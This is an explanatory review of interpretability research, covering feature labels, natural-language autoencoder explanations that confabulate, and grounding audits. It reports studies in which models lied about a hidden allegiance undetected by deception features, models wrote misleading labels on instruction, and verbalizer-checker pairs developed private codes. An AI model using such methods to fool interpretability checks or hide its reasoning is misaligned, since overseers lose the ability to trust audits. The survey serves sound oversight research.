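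Researchers designed sparse autoencoder features partly to avoid mixtures like those in BERT's neurons, but these newer features don't avoid them completely. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes a 2023 acknowledgement by Anthropic's researchers that some features might have further meanings hidden in their low activations. Topic B in the example above is one such hidden meaning.

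Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for OpenAI's highest-scoring labels, using 300 neurons drawn at random from those whose labels scored at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words or phrases that fit each label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. For recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

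Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday. Random pairings of labels and neurons had an F1 of zero, so the labels contained some information. But among these 300 neurons, a higher original score did not go with a higher F1 (correlation −0.1). Every score in the sample was already high, so the score may still be useful over its full range.

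Huang and colleagues also explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. In their example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001", so the label's precision is about 0.5. OpenAI's test used five top examples and five random ones, so the error shows up only if "2001" occurs in one of the random five. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%.

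Here the label is too broad, whereas in the ten-snippet example it was too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scoring measures detect both kinds of error. They took the correct description of a unit and either removed half of its positive cases at random or doubled their number by adding false ones, then checked whether the score fell. Correlation passed both tests when they sampled texts uniformly, but it often missed the false additions when they used a mix of top and random texts. On real units, adding false cases to the description lowered the score only 60% of the time with the mix, compared with more than 99% with uniform sampling.

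Uniform sampling is therefore better, although it takes many more texts to test a feature that rarely fires. But if the missing cases are all weak, I would not take the result as evidence that correlation is a reliable measure.

The check deletes strong and weak cases alike, but the label "topic A" leaves out only the weak ones. In that case, the incomplete label gets a higher correlation score than the complete one.

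One obvious remedy is to test labels deliberately on weak and negative examples, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does. Its interpreter sees up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's activation range. The test then uses different articles, with up to 50 activating examples from across that range and 50 inactive ones. A harder version takes its inactive examples from texts where a similar feature fires, so a label that captures only the general subject should do badly. In the ten-snippet example, sampling the lower quarters would show topic B to both the interpreter and the checker. It would not help with a topic so rare that it appears in neither set of articles.

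### Deception features that stay silent during lies

A label can also describe a feature's inputs correctly and still mislead someone who wants to know what the model is doing. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models lie and examined the features whose automatic labels mention deception. They adapted a party game in which players hide their allegiance. The prompt gives the model an invented transcript of five rounds and makes it the secret leader of one faction. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and an honest answer will probably lose the game. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

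The team then examined Gemma 2 with a public set of sparse autoencoders. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the lies, so an auditor who relied on them would usually have missed the lie. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

They also tried to control the lying by *steering*, setting a feature's strength by hand while the model writes. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, identity and concealment. Turning the deception features down did not stop the model from lying about its faction, although the same technique did keep it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once did occasionally prevent the lie, but it made the output badly incoherent. Turning up a feature labelled "People falling for deception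 or trickery" could also produce lies in response to prompts that otherwise led to honest answers.

DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate, or that the autoencoders may not isolate whatever produces strategic lying. A more mundane possibility is that a feature labelled "deception and betrayal" responds to text *about* deception. A model can deceive its listeners by falsely claiming to be a Liberal without mentioning deception. The label would then accurately describe the input, and the mistake would be using the feature as a lie detector. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could run the same features on stories about liars, on actual lies, and on true statements with the same wording as the lies.

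The study is a pilot, with between 2 and 30 trials per model and some lost records. Its prompt also told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so it can't show how often models lie unprompted. That matters less for the question about labels, since the models did lie and the features mostly did not activate. But this result covers only a handful of features in particular autoencoders, and it doesn't show that the models' activations contained no sign of lying.

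In a second experiment, the same team found that features taken together, without regard to their labels, separated responses that went along with insider trading from refusals. The most useful features in the smaller model included ones labelled "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Securities market regulation", which nobody searching for deception would pick. These features may only reflect the different wording of responses that carry out a trade and responses that refuse, so the result isn't good evidence of a hidden deception signal either.

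### Testing what a feature does

Ronge and colleagues point out that the standard procedure does not account for a feature's influence on behaviour, so labels need causal tests such as steering.

Huang and colleagues used a more targeted test. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years". One can run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. On most of their tasks, groups of neurons chosen by OpenAI's labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Groups chosen by their measured response to the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the relevant neurons existed, but the labels were a poor way to find them. However, the researchers never found a single neuron that could change the model's behaviour on its own, which suggests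 that labelling neurons one at a time is part of the problem.

A newer approach uses causal tests to improve labels as well as grade them. *From Input to Output* (2026) has an agent revise its explanation of a feature over several rounds, using evidence about when the feature activates and how the output changes when researchers intervene on the feature. Revision raised the first layer's score on output effects from 0.230 to 0.682. Even then, a good description of a feature's inputs did not guarantee a good description of its output effects. The first layer's explanations best predicted activation, but layer 24's had the higher final score on output effects.

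Causal tests can mislead too. Ronge and colleagues replicated Anthropic's steering work on Llama 3.1 and found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. A failed steering test may therefore mean the label is wrong or the researcher chose the wrong strength. The test is more informative when a known feature responds as expected under the same settings, as the banana feature did.

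### How good current labels are

The problem persists with better interpreters. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts assess the labels of 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 9B. Their verdicts implied that between 45% and 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the rest were noisy, meaning that the texts that activated them had no coherent pattern, so any specific label would mislead.

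These percentages are rough. Each expert reached a final verdict on only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended the verdicts to the others. Against a reference set of 233 features, the average F1 score over the categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand verdicts and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. One of the researchers made the reference set with help from Claude Opus 4.8, so the set isn't independent ground truth.

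A rule that relied only on automatic scores classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as noisy. In their sessions, the experts identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

Some failures can't be found by checking each label separately. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated a different feature. Both labels accurately described their features' examples. But someone who used the first feature to monitor words that begin with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common, and only a comparison of the two features revealed this gap.

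Bad labels can also make other interpreters look worse than they are when researchers grade them against those labels. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 cases in which a trained explainer scored badly against automatic labels. Poor labels accounted for 43.5% of the cases, and clear mistakes by the explainer for 27%. In some cases, the explainer's description was better than the label.

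One response is to collect labels from unrelated models. Kim and colleagues compared labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and treated agreement as a sign of reliability. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has a Qwen model and a Mistral model write labels and test each other's. This should catch mistakes specific to one model, and it makes collusion between labeller and checker less likely.

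Agreement among interpreters can't supply evidence that none of them saw. Three unrelated interpreters that see only the top five snippets will all write "topic A". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases, and they found that it can also sway people. One expert read the models' consensus before the examples and later changed three verdicts in its favour. The other two, who formed their own view first, did not.

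### Labels that mislead on instruction

All the failures so far could occur without deception by the interpreter. In 2025, Lermen, Dziemian and Antolín reported that language models instructed to mislead could produce deceptive feature labels that still scored well. Kim and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that fully automated labelling is fragile.

The ten-snippet example shows that misleading labels can score well, and such a demonstration also shows that a language model can find them on purpose. That is enough reason to change the scoring procedure.

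The demonstration is weak evidence about uninstructed models, because the instruction gives the model its aim. An uninstructed model would have to acquire a reason to hide certain features, recognise them from a few snippets, and write labels that score well. If the instructions or set-up supply any of these steps, success doesn't show whether the model would have managed that step alone. A failed demonstration would not be very reassuring, since the model might have misunderstood the task or made only a partial effort.

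To test an uninstructed interpreter, researchers could again compare its labels for sensitive and harmless features, and have an unrelated interpreter label the same features from the same examples. If only the first interpreter did worse on the sensitive ones, that would be suspicious but wouldn't prove deception. Safety training might make a model describe a feature for poisons as "chemistry" out of general caution rather than to mislead an auditor.

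The high rate of ordinary failure also makes deliberate mislabelling hard to detect. Suppose an interpreter labels 50% of the harmless features well but only 40% of the sensitive ones. Researchers would need nearly 400 features in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the interpreter mislabelled only the three or four most important features, the average would not noticeably change, so an auditor would have to test those features individually.

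## Explanations that rebuild an activation but state falsehoods

A high score seems harder to get for an NLA's explanation than for a feature label, because the reconstructor must rebuild thousands of numbers from a few sentences. But a false sentence can still help it do that. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and then gives the man's real name. The NLA's explanation correctly said that the passage was about somebody's real name, but it gave three different names, all wrong. The reconstructor may have needed little more than the general idea to rebuild the activation.

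### Why a good reconstruction doesn't certify truth

Dingeto and Šekrst and Geld both argue that this is a flaw in the test itself. Their argument has three premises:

1. An explanation earns its score by containing enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation.
2. A false claim that leaves the rebuilt activation unchanged doesn't lower the score.
3. Many claims in real explanations have almost no effect on the rebuilt activation.

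It follows that an explanation can score well even if most of its claims are false.

Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation with two claims: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. An auditor would most want to know about the second claim, but the apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second claim would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to shift the rebuilt activation.

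The NLA's loss function rewards explanations for rebuilding the activation and has no term for truth. A control in Dingeto's audit suggests that accuracy and score are only loosely related. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reconstructor for a Qwen model scored 0.27 when given the beginning of the input text itself, an accurate record of the input, and 0.84 when given the NLA's explanation. The reconstructor was trained on explanations rather than ordinary prose. This explains part of the gap, though Dingeto thinks it explains less than half.

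An explanation can include a falsehood without increasing the reconstruction error, because two texts that produce the same reconstruction have the same error. Verbalizers write under a length limit, so training should gradually replace sentences that don't improve the reconstruction with ones that do. But this pressure doesn't depend on truth, so training would favor a false sentence that improves the reconstruction over a true one that doesn't.

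How many claims have almost no effect is an empirical question, and it needs a measure that works on single claims.

### Grounding, and an audit of a released verbalizer

Dingeto calls this measure *grounding*. Let $z$ be an explanation and $z_{\neg c}$ the same explanation with one claim $c$ reversed and everything else left alone. Then

$$\tilde r(z) = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}, \qquad \Delta \tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

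where $h$ is the real activation, $\hat h$ is the one rebuilt from the text, and the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong to them. A claim is grounded if the drop $\Delta \tilde r(c)$ exceeds some threshold $\tau$.

Take an invented explanation, "a news report about a flood in Portugal in 2019", with a score of 0.84.

| Claim | Reversed to | New score | Drop |
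|---|---|---|---|
| flood | election | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| Portugal | Chile | 0.800 | 0.040 |
| 2019 | 2011 | 0.835 | 0.005 |

With a threshold of 0.05, only "flood" is grounded. With a threshold of 0.02, "Portugal" is too. If the report was actually about a flood in Chile in 2019, then the reconstruction depends somewhat on a false claim, "Portugal", and hardly depends on a true one, "2019". Grounding therefore measures whether the score gives any information about a claim, not whether the claim is true.

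In July 2026, Dingeto applied this test to a released verbalizer for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its explanations of activations from ordinary web text scored 0.84 on average. One language model picked out 1,517 salient, specific claims from the explanations, and another wrote a reversed version of each. At a threshold of 0.05, 2.1% of the claims (about 32) were grounded, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 2.9%. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. Reversals that should have had no effect moved the score by less than 0.017 in 95% of cases, so even the lowest threshold is above the noise.

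The first model that Dingeto tried for the reversals made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often rewrote the words around the claim too, and these extra changes made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The model Dingeto used for the final figures made valid edits 99% of the time.

Dingeto describes the 2% as a lower bound. In a control, the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test were equally insensitive to specific claims, the true share would be about 7.5%, or 15% at the most lenient threshold. This correction is rough because nobody knows whether the same sensitivity applies. The test could also miss grounded claims that an explanation repeats. If an explanation mentions a flood in three places, reversing one mention leaves two others for the reconstructor to use. The explanation's words do matter collectively, since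 masking all the content words cut the score from 0.84 to 0.04.

The audit shows that, for nearly every individual claim, a good score is no evidence that the claim is true. It doesn't show that 98% of the claims were false, but a reader would need some other reason to believe them.

Much of the problem seems to lie in the activation itself. Probes recovered specific facts about the text only about 6% of the time after correction for chance, compared with 18% for its general meaning. Most of the missing details were therefore probably absent from the activation, or at least not in a form that a linear probe could find. An ideal verbalizer would have left them out, but this one had been trained on specific summaries during its warm start and kept supplying specifics.

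### Picking the right activation and the true account

If true versions of a claim usually scored even slightly higher than false ones, one could use the reconstructor to choose between them. Denamganaï (2026) tested this method in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* and found that it mostly fails.

The paper treats training and oversight as different games. In oversight, a person has to decide which of several accounts of one activation is true, whereas the verbalizer never faces competing accounts in training. Training doesn't reward an explanation for ruling out a false account, so there is no particular reason to expect it to do so.

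Denamganaï used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from near the end of real chat conversations. The NLA's own reconstructor stood in for the human reader. It rebuilt an activation from each candidate account, and the account with the reconstruction closest to the real activation won. The reconstructor has advantages over a person because it was trained together with the verbalizer and has access to the real activation.

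The correct account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations, eight for each of 40 conversations. Denamganaï calls this task *identification*. In the other task, *discrimination*, the correct account was compared with versions of itself in which a separate model had altered one claim. In a description of a user's question about compliance, for example, the model changed "trademark" to "copyright". A judge model confirmed that the meaning had changed. The original won only 60.2% of these comparisons over 35 conversations (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), compared with 50% expected by chance. Altering two or four claims instead of one made little difference.

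When Denamganaï used the altered explanations to pick out the matching activation from among 40, the choice was correct 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

The geometry explains why a false word costs so little. The reconstruction already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. Treating these as the short sides of a right-angled triangle gives a new error of

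$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06$$

degrees, an increase of about 0.06. This matches the average increase that Denamganaï measured for the one-claim rivals. In terms of the squared error that training minimises, it is a rise of about half a percent. Substituting an account of a different conversation adds almost 24 degrees. Even a light rewording that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as a false claim in nearly the same words.

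The 60.2% is harder to interpret than it looks, because the experiment assumes that the verbalizer's original account is true. Denamganaï states this assumption openly, but verbalizers confabulate a lot. If the claim that the other model altered was already false, the comparison was between two falsehoods, and one would expect the original to win about half the time. Suppose a share $p$ of the altered claims were true to begin with, and the original won a share $s$ of those comparisons. Then

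$$0.602 = p\,s + (1-p)\times 0.5$$

If half of the claims were true, $s$ is about 0.70. If only a quarter were, it is about 0.91, which would be respectable discrimination. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the reconstructor than it appears from the headline figure. Repeating the test after people had checked the original claims against the conversation would settle this and wouldn't be expensive.

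The reconstructor shows some sign of responding to meaning. Random word swaps, which didn't reliably make a claim false, left the comparison at 48% to 51%. Denamganaï had predicted that fluent falsehoods would be harder to reject than random swaps, but they were easier. However, the intervals overlap, and all the results come from one checkpoint. Every tested claim was about the conversation, so someone with the transcript could presumably have answered without an interpreter. How well an NLA discriminates between competing accounts of a model's plans remains untested.

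### Starting an NLA from false explanations

If the score hardly depends on whether individual claims are true, an NLA that begins with false explanations should be able to train successfully without ever becoming truthful. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code. In each run, they changed only the guesses Claude writes for the warm start. They used 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and their normally trained NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, slightly below the 0.75 Anthropic got with more data.

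In the mildest experiment, they added one sentence to every warm-start explanation: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." (The Roman senator Cato is said to have ended his speeches this way.) After the warm start, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with the sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, about 12% of the run. The sentence used part of a 150-token budget and gave the reconstructor no information, because it was the same every time.

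Next they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the explanations so that it would be hard to remove. For example, Claude wrote that a list's momentum resembled Carthage's merchant networks. These references disappeared almost as fast. Only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 iterations, and 0.6% after 200. At the end of the run, 2 out of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed any fondness for it.

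These two results are reassuring about a slant unrelated to the activation, but less so about one that varies with the content. If the warm-start texts described every refusal as a matter of principle, that phrase would help the reconstructor by indicating that the text contained a refusal. Training might well keep the phrase even if the subject refused for some other reason.

In the last experiment, Claude had to write statements that were related to the text but false. It mostly complied. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, it claimed that the craft came from medieval Portuguese fishing villages. But it nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. After a warm start on these statements, the NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for the normal NLA. By the end of reinforcement learning, the gap had almost closed, at 0.68 against 0.70.

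The explanations did not become true during training. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations of 1,000 unseen texts into claims and checked each against the text, with partial credit. The share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to only 0.7% for the NLA with the false start, and fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning for the normal NLA. The normal NLA was still about ten times as accurate as the other, but their scores differed by only 0.02.

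Someone reading only the FVE could not have told which NLA had begun with false explanations. But the normal NLA was mostly wrong too, so this compares two poor interpreters of a small model. Beginning with false explanations might harm a better NLA more.

It is also unclear how the false explanations carried so much information. A few true words may have carried most of it, in which case the rest of each explanation added little. An activation taken at the end of a text is largely about what comes next, and both NLAs usually quoted the final token correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the paragraph about the final token reached an FVE of 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may have varied regularly with the text in a way that the reconstructor learned to decode, which would make them a private code.

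### How often explanations are wrong

Lek and colleagues measured the same problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model used only the explanation to answer questions about the source text. Another compared each claim in the explanation with the text.

| Subject | Classification questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of tokens in such claims |
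|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An unsupported claim need not be false. A claim about how the text will probably continue could correctly report what the subject model predicts, even though nothing in the text supports it. The figures also depend on the judge. Using a different one, Dingeto put the share of false claims for Qwen at about 75%. With either judge, most specific statements in these explanations are unreliable, yet a reader could use the explanations to answer about four in five questions about the text.

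Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconcile these facts by separating themes from details. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims from explanations by the Opus 4.6 NLA and check them against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities, and 24% of those about details. The false claims were usually near misses. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a famous chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

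They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several of them. They advise reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming anything important by another method. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice is least useful where people most need it. Independent methods exist for ordinary behaviour, but there may be none for hidden aims in a production model, which would leave the reader with only the themes. All these figures are for claims about the input text, and the Anthropic team says they don't carry over to claims about what the model is thinking.

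When the Anthropic team deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction most, losing a false claim on the right topic hurt it less, and losing an irrelevant claim hurt it least. Šekrst and Geld attribute this order to how close the claims are to the activation's content. True claims tend to be closest, followed by near misses and then unrelated claims, so the order would be the same even if truth itself made no difference. Separating the two explanations requires true and false claims that are about equally close, and Denamganaï's one-word rivals are the nearest thing to such a test so far. The Anthropic team itself calls the reconstructor only a weak verifier of single claims, because the trends were noisy.

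Anthropic reported a flat error rate for its Claude models, but in small open models the rate rises during training. One example is the fall from 21% to 7.6% on Qwen. In another, Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose together with FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't eliminate confabulation. These correlations don't show that it causes confabulation, though, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate strongly.

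The explanations became more useful over the same period. Lek and colleagues compared the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer when given the right explanation and when given the explanation of a very similar text. The right explanation made the correct answer about two to three times as probable at the start, and about three to eleven times as probable a few hundred updates later. A plausible reason for both trends is that training rewards specific wording. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty helps the reconstructor more than the word "history" does, but it also adds a false claim.

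### Steering with edited explanations

Anthropic's best evidence that explanations describe something real comes from interventions rather than from the score, such as the change of rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the couplet about the carrot. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and the original explanation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steer with

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

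where $h$ is the subject's activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When they instead replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6's rhyme did not change, although the same replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

The edited explanation for the couplet contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the NLA's explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations at the last token of the formula and steered with the difference. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction,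 and it still always answered with a number. They conclude that the explanation captured a belief the model held before choosing its answer.

Šekrst and Geld accept the result but object to calling the state a "belief". The added direction might work like an extra line in the prompt about a penalty for even numbers. The state would then be causally connected to the choice, but it could be a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of output, and either would respond to steering in the same way as a belief. They also point out that the evidence comes from the model's behavior after the intervention. A word that pointed to the same region but described it wrongly would have had an equally high reconstruction score.

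Part of the effect could also come from the reconstructor's ability to write an idea into an activation, whatever the original explanation contained. To check, researchers could apply the same edit at a token where the subject shows no sign of the plan, or edit a claim they know to be false. If those edits steered the model equally well, steering would be poor evidence that the unedited claim was true. The reward experiment is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus 4.6 chose even numbers at all, and the researchers report that the behaviour doesn't seem to replicate through the public interface.

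### Attempts to reduce confabulation

The simplest remedy is to generate several explanations and keep the most truthful. Dingeto had an outside judge choose the best of five, and the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Choosing among samples helps little when nearly all of them are mostly wrong. Rewarding the verbalizer for grounding didn't work either. The reward went up because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. The claim-by-claim audit found no improvement.

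In September 2026, Lek and colleagues proposed a richer reconstruction task. They start from another limit of the ordinary one. For an activation $H$ and a guess $u$, both of length 1, the squared error is $2 - 2\,H\cdot u$. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit explanation $z$, the best possible guess points along $\mu(z)$, and its expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

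The expected error depends only on the average of the activations that an explanation leaves possible. If four equally likely activations point up, down, left and right, a true explanation that rules out up and down leaves left and right, whose average is still zero. The expected error stays at 2, the same as with no explanation. So the ordinary score can fail to reward a true claim, as well as failing to penalise a false one.

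Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", text that rules out "up" now helps the reconstructor, so the verbalizer earns reward for including it. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness. Confabulation still grew, but less than with ordinary NLAs, and the explanations had fewer writing defects. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward still favours text that predicts the activation, so it may still reward unsupported wording.

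A more direct approach is to reward accuracy. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a model to rebuild the source text from one activation. A separate model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text. During training, they sample eight reconstructions per activation and score each on gist, detail, and whether its names and numbers match the source. They then train the model to make the better reconstructions more likely. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat the strongest earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points on questions about gist (from 45.4% to 62.5%) and 9.3 on questions about detail. On clinical summaries, which were unlike the training texts, it invented patients' names far less often than interpreters trained on question answering.

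In the version with the best gist score, the share of outputs that were largely repeated phrases also rose, from 1.5% to 36.6%. One model both supplied the training rewards and graded the main test, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's biases. The clinical test used a different grader.

For an auditor, the bigger limitation is that Zhao and colleagues can reward accuracy only where they have a source text to compare with, and there is no such text for a model's suspicions. Their method makes an interpreter better at recovering a passage that the auditor usually already has. It is an open question whether the interpreter's honesty about names carries over to its claims about the subject model's reasoning. Denamganaï suggests adding a term to NLA training that rewards distinguishing true accounts from similar false ones, but this has the same limitation because somebody has to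 supply accounts known to be true.

Dingeto's own remedy, called RECAP, changes the subject model instead of the interpreter. It trains small linear classifiers alongside the subject model to push it to keep chosen content readable in its activations. The test used Pythia-160M, a very small model, and the chosen content was the presence of 64 common words. A new verbalizer trained on this model was right about 44% of the words it stated, compared with 6% for an ordinary version of the model. A fresh probe separated the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.965, compared with 0.823. Any loss in the model's language ability was too small to distinguish from zero.

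This only works for content chosen in advance. For words outside the list, probes did no better on the treated model than on the ordinary one. Most of the effect also disappears after 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, so a developer would have to keep them running. Even on the treated model, a probe identifies the chosen words more accurately than the verbalizer does. Dingeto therefore recommends using the verbalizer to propose claims and the probe to check them.

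## Private codes between an interpreter and its checker

The NLA that began with false explanations rebuilt activations almost as well as the normal one, so its text must still have carried information about them. One possibility is a private code between the interpreter and its checker, which would earn them full reward while misleading a human reader.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis studied how such conventions arise. In his signalling game, as Denamganaï describes it, a speaker sees some state of the world and sends a message. A listener, who sees only the message, then acts. Both players earn a reward if the action fits the state. Lewis argued that a signal gets its meaning only from the players' convention.

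Suppose there are two equally likely states, a forest and a market, and two signals, the words "forest" and "market". The speaker can use the words in their ordinary sense or swap them, and the listener can take them literally or swap them back. The table shows how often the pair earns the reward.

| | Listener takes the words literally | Listener swaps them back |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker uses the ordinary meanings | 100% | 0% |
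| Speaker swaps the meanings | 0% | 100% |

The players earn full reward whether they keep the ordinary English meanings or swap them, and nothing in the game favours the ordinary ones. An English speaker who overheard players using the swapped meanings would misinterpret them every time. Neither player gains by returning to ordinary English alone, because the reward would drop to zero until the other followed.

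The starting point largely decides which convention wins. Let $p$ be the probability that the speaker uses the ordinary meanings and $q$ the probability that the listener takes the words literally. The expected reward is

$$R = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial p} = 2q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial q} = 2p - 1$$

If both players start at 0.9, both derivatives are positive, and learning moves the pair towards ordinary English. If both start at 0.4, learning moves them towards the swap. If both start at exactly 0.5, both derivatives are zero, and a chance fluctuation determines which way they move.

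Larger vocabularies allow many more codes. With 12 places and 12 words, 12! (about 479 million) one-to-one codes earn full reward, and only one of them is ordinary English.

### How a verbalizer and reconstructor could settle on one

In an NLA, the verbalizer is the speaker, the activation is the state, and the reconstructor is the listener. The human reader isn't a player. Denamganaï compares this to zero-shot coordination, in which agents that trained only with each other have to work with a new partner.

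The reconstructor learns how the verbalizer uses words, whatever those words mean in English. Under squared error, its best response to an explanation $z$ is the average of the activations for which the verbalizer writes $z$:

$$AR^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$$

Suppose a verbalizer describes 100 forest stories and 100 market stories. By chance, it writes "market" for 60 of the forest stories and 40 of the market stories, and "forest" for the rest. Let $F$ and $M$ be the average activations for the two kinds of story and $D$ the distance between them. The reconstructor learns to turn "market" into $0.6F + 0.4M$ and "forest" into $0.4F + 0.6M$. For a typical forest story, the false word "market" gives a squared error of $0.16D^2$, while the true word "forest" gives $0.36D^2$. Reinforcement learning therefore makes "market" more likely for forest stories, and the reconstructor adjusts to the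 new usage.

Neither model ever needs to represent that the word is false, but a reader who trusts the text ends up as misinformed as if one of them had lied.

### Codes in invented stories

Dingeto looked for private codes in the template texts, where the truth was known exactly. Each story had five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The model being interpreted was a small network trained from scratch on 120,000 such stories, and Dingeto recorded its activation before the activity and ending appeared.

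The verbalizer and reconstructor were language models with half a billion parameters. Dingeto first trained them on accurate descriptions of whole stories. He then trained the reconstructor on the verbalizer's texts, while training the verbalizer on its own samples that gave the best reconstructions.

Private codes appeared in all five standard runs. Three runs used these stories, and two used a marketplace scenario with different vocabularies and a less rigid template. In one example, the explanation scored 0.94. The table shows how grounded each stated word was when Dingeto replaced it with another of the same type.

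| Slot | True word | Stated word | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the reconstruction depended on three false words but not on the one true word. "Paint" is the oddest of the three. The activation held nothing about the activity, so the word must have given the reconstructor other information, perhaps part of the name or place, though the example doesn't show which.

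A lack of information doesn't fully explain the codes. A probe could read one slot perfectly from the activation, yet the verbalizer stated it correctly only 44% to 96% of the time, depending on the run. The reconstruction depended on the stated word at least 76% of the time in every run. So in the run with 44% accuracy, at least 32% of the words stated for that slot were false, yet the reconstruction depended on them.

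### Replacing the reconstructor

The drops in the table don't yet show that the convention is private. "Market" might help because the subject represents markets and forests in similar ways. If so, the word would help any competent reader. Many of the near misses in real NLA explanations probably help for the same reason.

To separate the two cases, Dingeto trained another reconstructor without using any of the pair's explanations, then repeated the word replacements with this reconstructor as the checker. In slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded.

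The false words helped only the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer, while the true claims also helped the new one. The false words must therefore depend on a code that the verbalizer and its original reconstructor learned together. If the new reconstructor were simply worse, the true claims would have lost their effect too. If the false words were close to the truth, they would have kept some of their effect, because the new reconstructor could also use the general idea.

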